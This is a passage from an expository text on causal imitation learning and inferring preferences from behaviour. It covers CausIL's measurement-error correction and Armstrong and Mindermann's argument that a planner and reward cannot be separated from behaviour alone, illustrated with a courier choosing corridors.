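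Long tasks remain difficult. Tagor and colleagues report that Causal GAIL achieved 84.6 per cent of the expert's performance in a medium maze, 13.1 per cent in a large one and 0 per cent when a humanoid robot had to cross a medium maze. Copying actions with the same selected variables achieved 88.9, 71.2 and 30.8 per cent on the same tasks. Their own methods combine the criterion with IQ-Learn and a related algorithm, and use only a fixed window of recent steps. These methods averaged 90 per cent of the expert's success rate, while methods that ignored the causal structure almost always failed. The window is valid only if older events have no direct influence, and the tests measured success, not whether the learned rewards were correct.

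All of this requires a correct causal diagram. In the courier's building, drawing an arrow from an unrecorded floor to the choice of corridor assumes that missing information is part of the explanation. For cases where the causal structure is unavailable, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues use partial identification in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, which gives bounds instead of a single answer.

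Some hidden variables affect the expert without the expert seeing them. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) handle these as well as variables that only the expert sees. They use earlier parts of the trajectory as instruments, variables that help predict the current state but are unrelated to the hidden noise in the current action. The variation in the state that comes from the instruments is therefore free of that noise. They bound the resulting loss in performance, and their method outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks.

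### Noisy proxies of a hidden state

A learner may have an imperfect measurement of the missing variable. If it knows how often the sensor is wrong, it can correct for the errors, as with the courier's camera. Bo and Ghassami (2026) show in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* that two imperfect sources of information can replace that knowledge. Their method, CausIL, estimates how often the expert would take each action if someone set the recorded state to s and left the hidden state alone.

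For example, suppose the courier decides according to how the floor was on the previous trip, and always takes the long corridor if it was wet. The office sends out more parcels when the floor is dry. The learner knows when the courier was loaded and has readings from a damp sensor, but not the state of the floor. It divides the loaded trips by what happened on the trip before:

| Previous trip | Sensor had read "wet" | Courier now takes the long corridor |
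|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | 74% | 90% |
| Loaded | 38% | 30% |

A difference of 36 points in the readings goes with a difference of 60 points in the choices. Over all trips, loaded or not, the sensor reads "wet" 68 per cent of the time, 6 points below the first row. The estimate is therefore 90 − 6 × 60/36, or 80 per cent. The numbers come from a floor that is wet 80 per cent of the time and a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time, so the estimate is correct, although the calculation uses neither fact. If the two rows are equally common, counting loaded trips would give only 60 per cent, because parcels tend to go out when the floor is dry.

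For any finite number of readings and states, the same calculation is

P(action if the state is set to s) = P_{A|Z,s} (P_{W|Z,s})⁻¹ P_W

where Z is the previous recorded state and W is the sensor reading. The first two factors are tables of the probabilities of actions and readings for each Z, and P_W gives the overall frequency of each reading. The sensor may respond only to the hidden state, and the previous recorded state may influence the present action only through the present recorded state and the hidden one. Both sources also need at least as many distinct values as the hidden state, and the readings must vary enough with Z for the inverse to exist.

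CausIL then always takes the most frequent action. The loaded robot would use the long corridor every time and differ from the courier on 20 per cent of trips. Its policy does not use sensor readings, so switching to a worse sensor would not require a new policy, but wet floors becoming rarer could. When nothing changes between training and use, ordinary imitation with the sensor reading is usually better, as Bo and Ghassami acknowledge.

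In simulations, CausIL was more stable than ordinary imitation when the sensor or the dynamics changed. Bo and Ghassami also used real intensive-care measurements, with blood lactate as the hidden state. The data contain no treatment decisions, so they simulated a doctor who follows the assumed rule. CausIL had the lower error, but this does not show that real doctors satisfy the assumptions. CausIL returns a policy and no reward, so it cannot predict what the courier would do in a building with different corridors.

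### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

Further observations can separate the four courier explanations because each one limits how the couriers turn preferences into choices. Without such a limit, more observation does not help. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p,R). R is the reward function, and the planner p, which includes all biases and errors, turns a reward function into behaviour. A pair fits if p(R) equals the observed policy π.

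Every reward function is compatible with the person's policy π under some planner, since a planner could ignore the reward and always output π. Three pairs of planner and reward function that produce π are especially simple. In the first, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner always outputs π. In the second, each action the person takes has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, the person's actions have a reward of −1 instead, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

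The same reversal works for any pair of planner p and reward R. Let −p be the planner defined by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so a courier who hates water and plans sensibly behaves exactly like one who loves water and always plans against their own wishes. Both take the long corridor on 80 per cent of trips, and on 27 per cent after the water is drained. Observing an expert in two environments can determine the reward up to a constant if the learner knows how the expert plans. A learner without that knowledge can't tell these two couriers apart, because they behave the same in every environment.

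Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that a learner with no assumptions about the planner risks a large loss. Whatever policy the learner follows, some possible reward makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

Preferring simple explanations does not reliably identify the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Running any pair that fits produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into one of the three simple pairs. Those three are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. Reversing a pair also takes only a few lines, so simplicity barely distinguishes a reward from its negative.

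These proofs assume a programming language that can express the operations briefly. Even a slight difference in length matters, because a prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit turns a ten-bit difference into odds of about 1,000 to 1. But the wrong explanation is not guaranteed to be the longer one. A language with equally short commands for maximizing and minimizing would give the sensible courier and the reversed one almost the same probability.

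Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the simplest ones. Part of their argument is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is weak evidence by itself, because any description of the behaviour must include such details. Their better argument is that judgements of rationality contain information that behaviour does not. Studies have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about the rational choice between certain gambles and sometimes change their minds.

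The conjecture could still be false. If the shortest program for the courier's behaviour stores a dislike of water and plans from it, the sensible explanation is also among the simplest. But it would only tie with the other simplest explanations, including the reversed courier.

### Replies that add assumptions or data

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the problem is hopeless, but they argue that a learner needs normative assumptions that it cannot derive from observation alone. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. One example is MP-IRL's assumption that doctors are experts. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which rules out mistaken beliefs as an explanation.

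A weaker assumption is that people take the best action most often. This excludes the reversed courier, and Skalse and Abate show that it can be enough to find the optimal policies. The assumption fails when a person's beliefs are wrong enough. If only 5 per cent of crossings end in a fall that lowers the reward by 11.9, the short corridor is actually better by 0.4. A courier who believes the risk is 20 per cent still takes the long corridor on 80 per cent of trips, so the learner would recommend that corridor.

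Another approach is to model particular biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman inferred people's preferences together with short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue the immediate future. This works for biases included in the model. If the courier always takes the left-hand corridor out of habit and the model doesn't include habits, the learner will infer that the courier likes that corridor. A flexible planner that starts close to Boltzmann choice and adapts to the data may cover more biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first attempt, but it still depends on the person's actual planning being close enough to the starting point.

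Tasks with known rewards provide better evidence about the planner. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, whose reward is plausibly 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. With this reward fixed and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the direction of their serves reveals what they believe about their chances of winning. The learner could also reuse the earlier game in which the courier loses 10 points for each fall. At a 10 per cent risk, a courier who wants points takes the long corridor on 73 per cent of trips, as before, while one who plans against their own wishes takes it on 27 per cent.

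The game separates the two only if the learner knows that the courier wants points and plans the same way in the game as at work. A courier who wanted to lose points and planned against that wish would also take the long corridor on 73 per cent of trips. An assumption about what someone wants is easier to defend for a tennis match than for a delivery, because there is independent reason to think that players want to win.

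Asking the courier provides another kind of data. If the courier says they hate wet shoes, the reversed explanation becomes hard to believe, but speech is also behaviour, and a planner that reverses every wish could produce the same words. The learner has to assume that people usually try to describe their preferences truthfully. Even then, the answers may be unstable, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people judge their own values. Answers still help distinguish the four explanations of the courier's behaviour. For example, if the courier says "the floor was dry that day", the learner can start recording whether the floor is wet.
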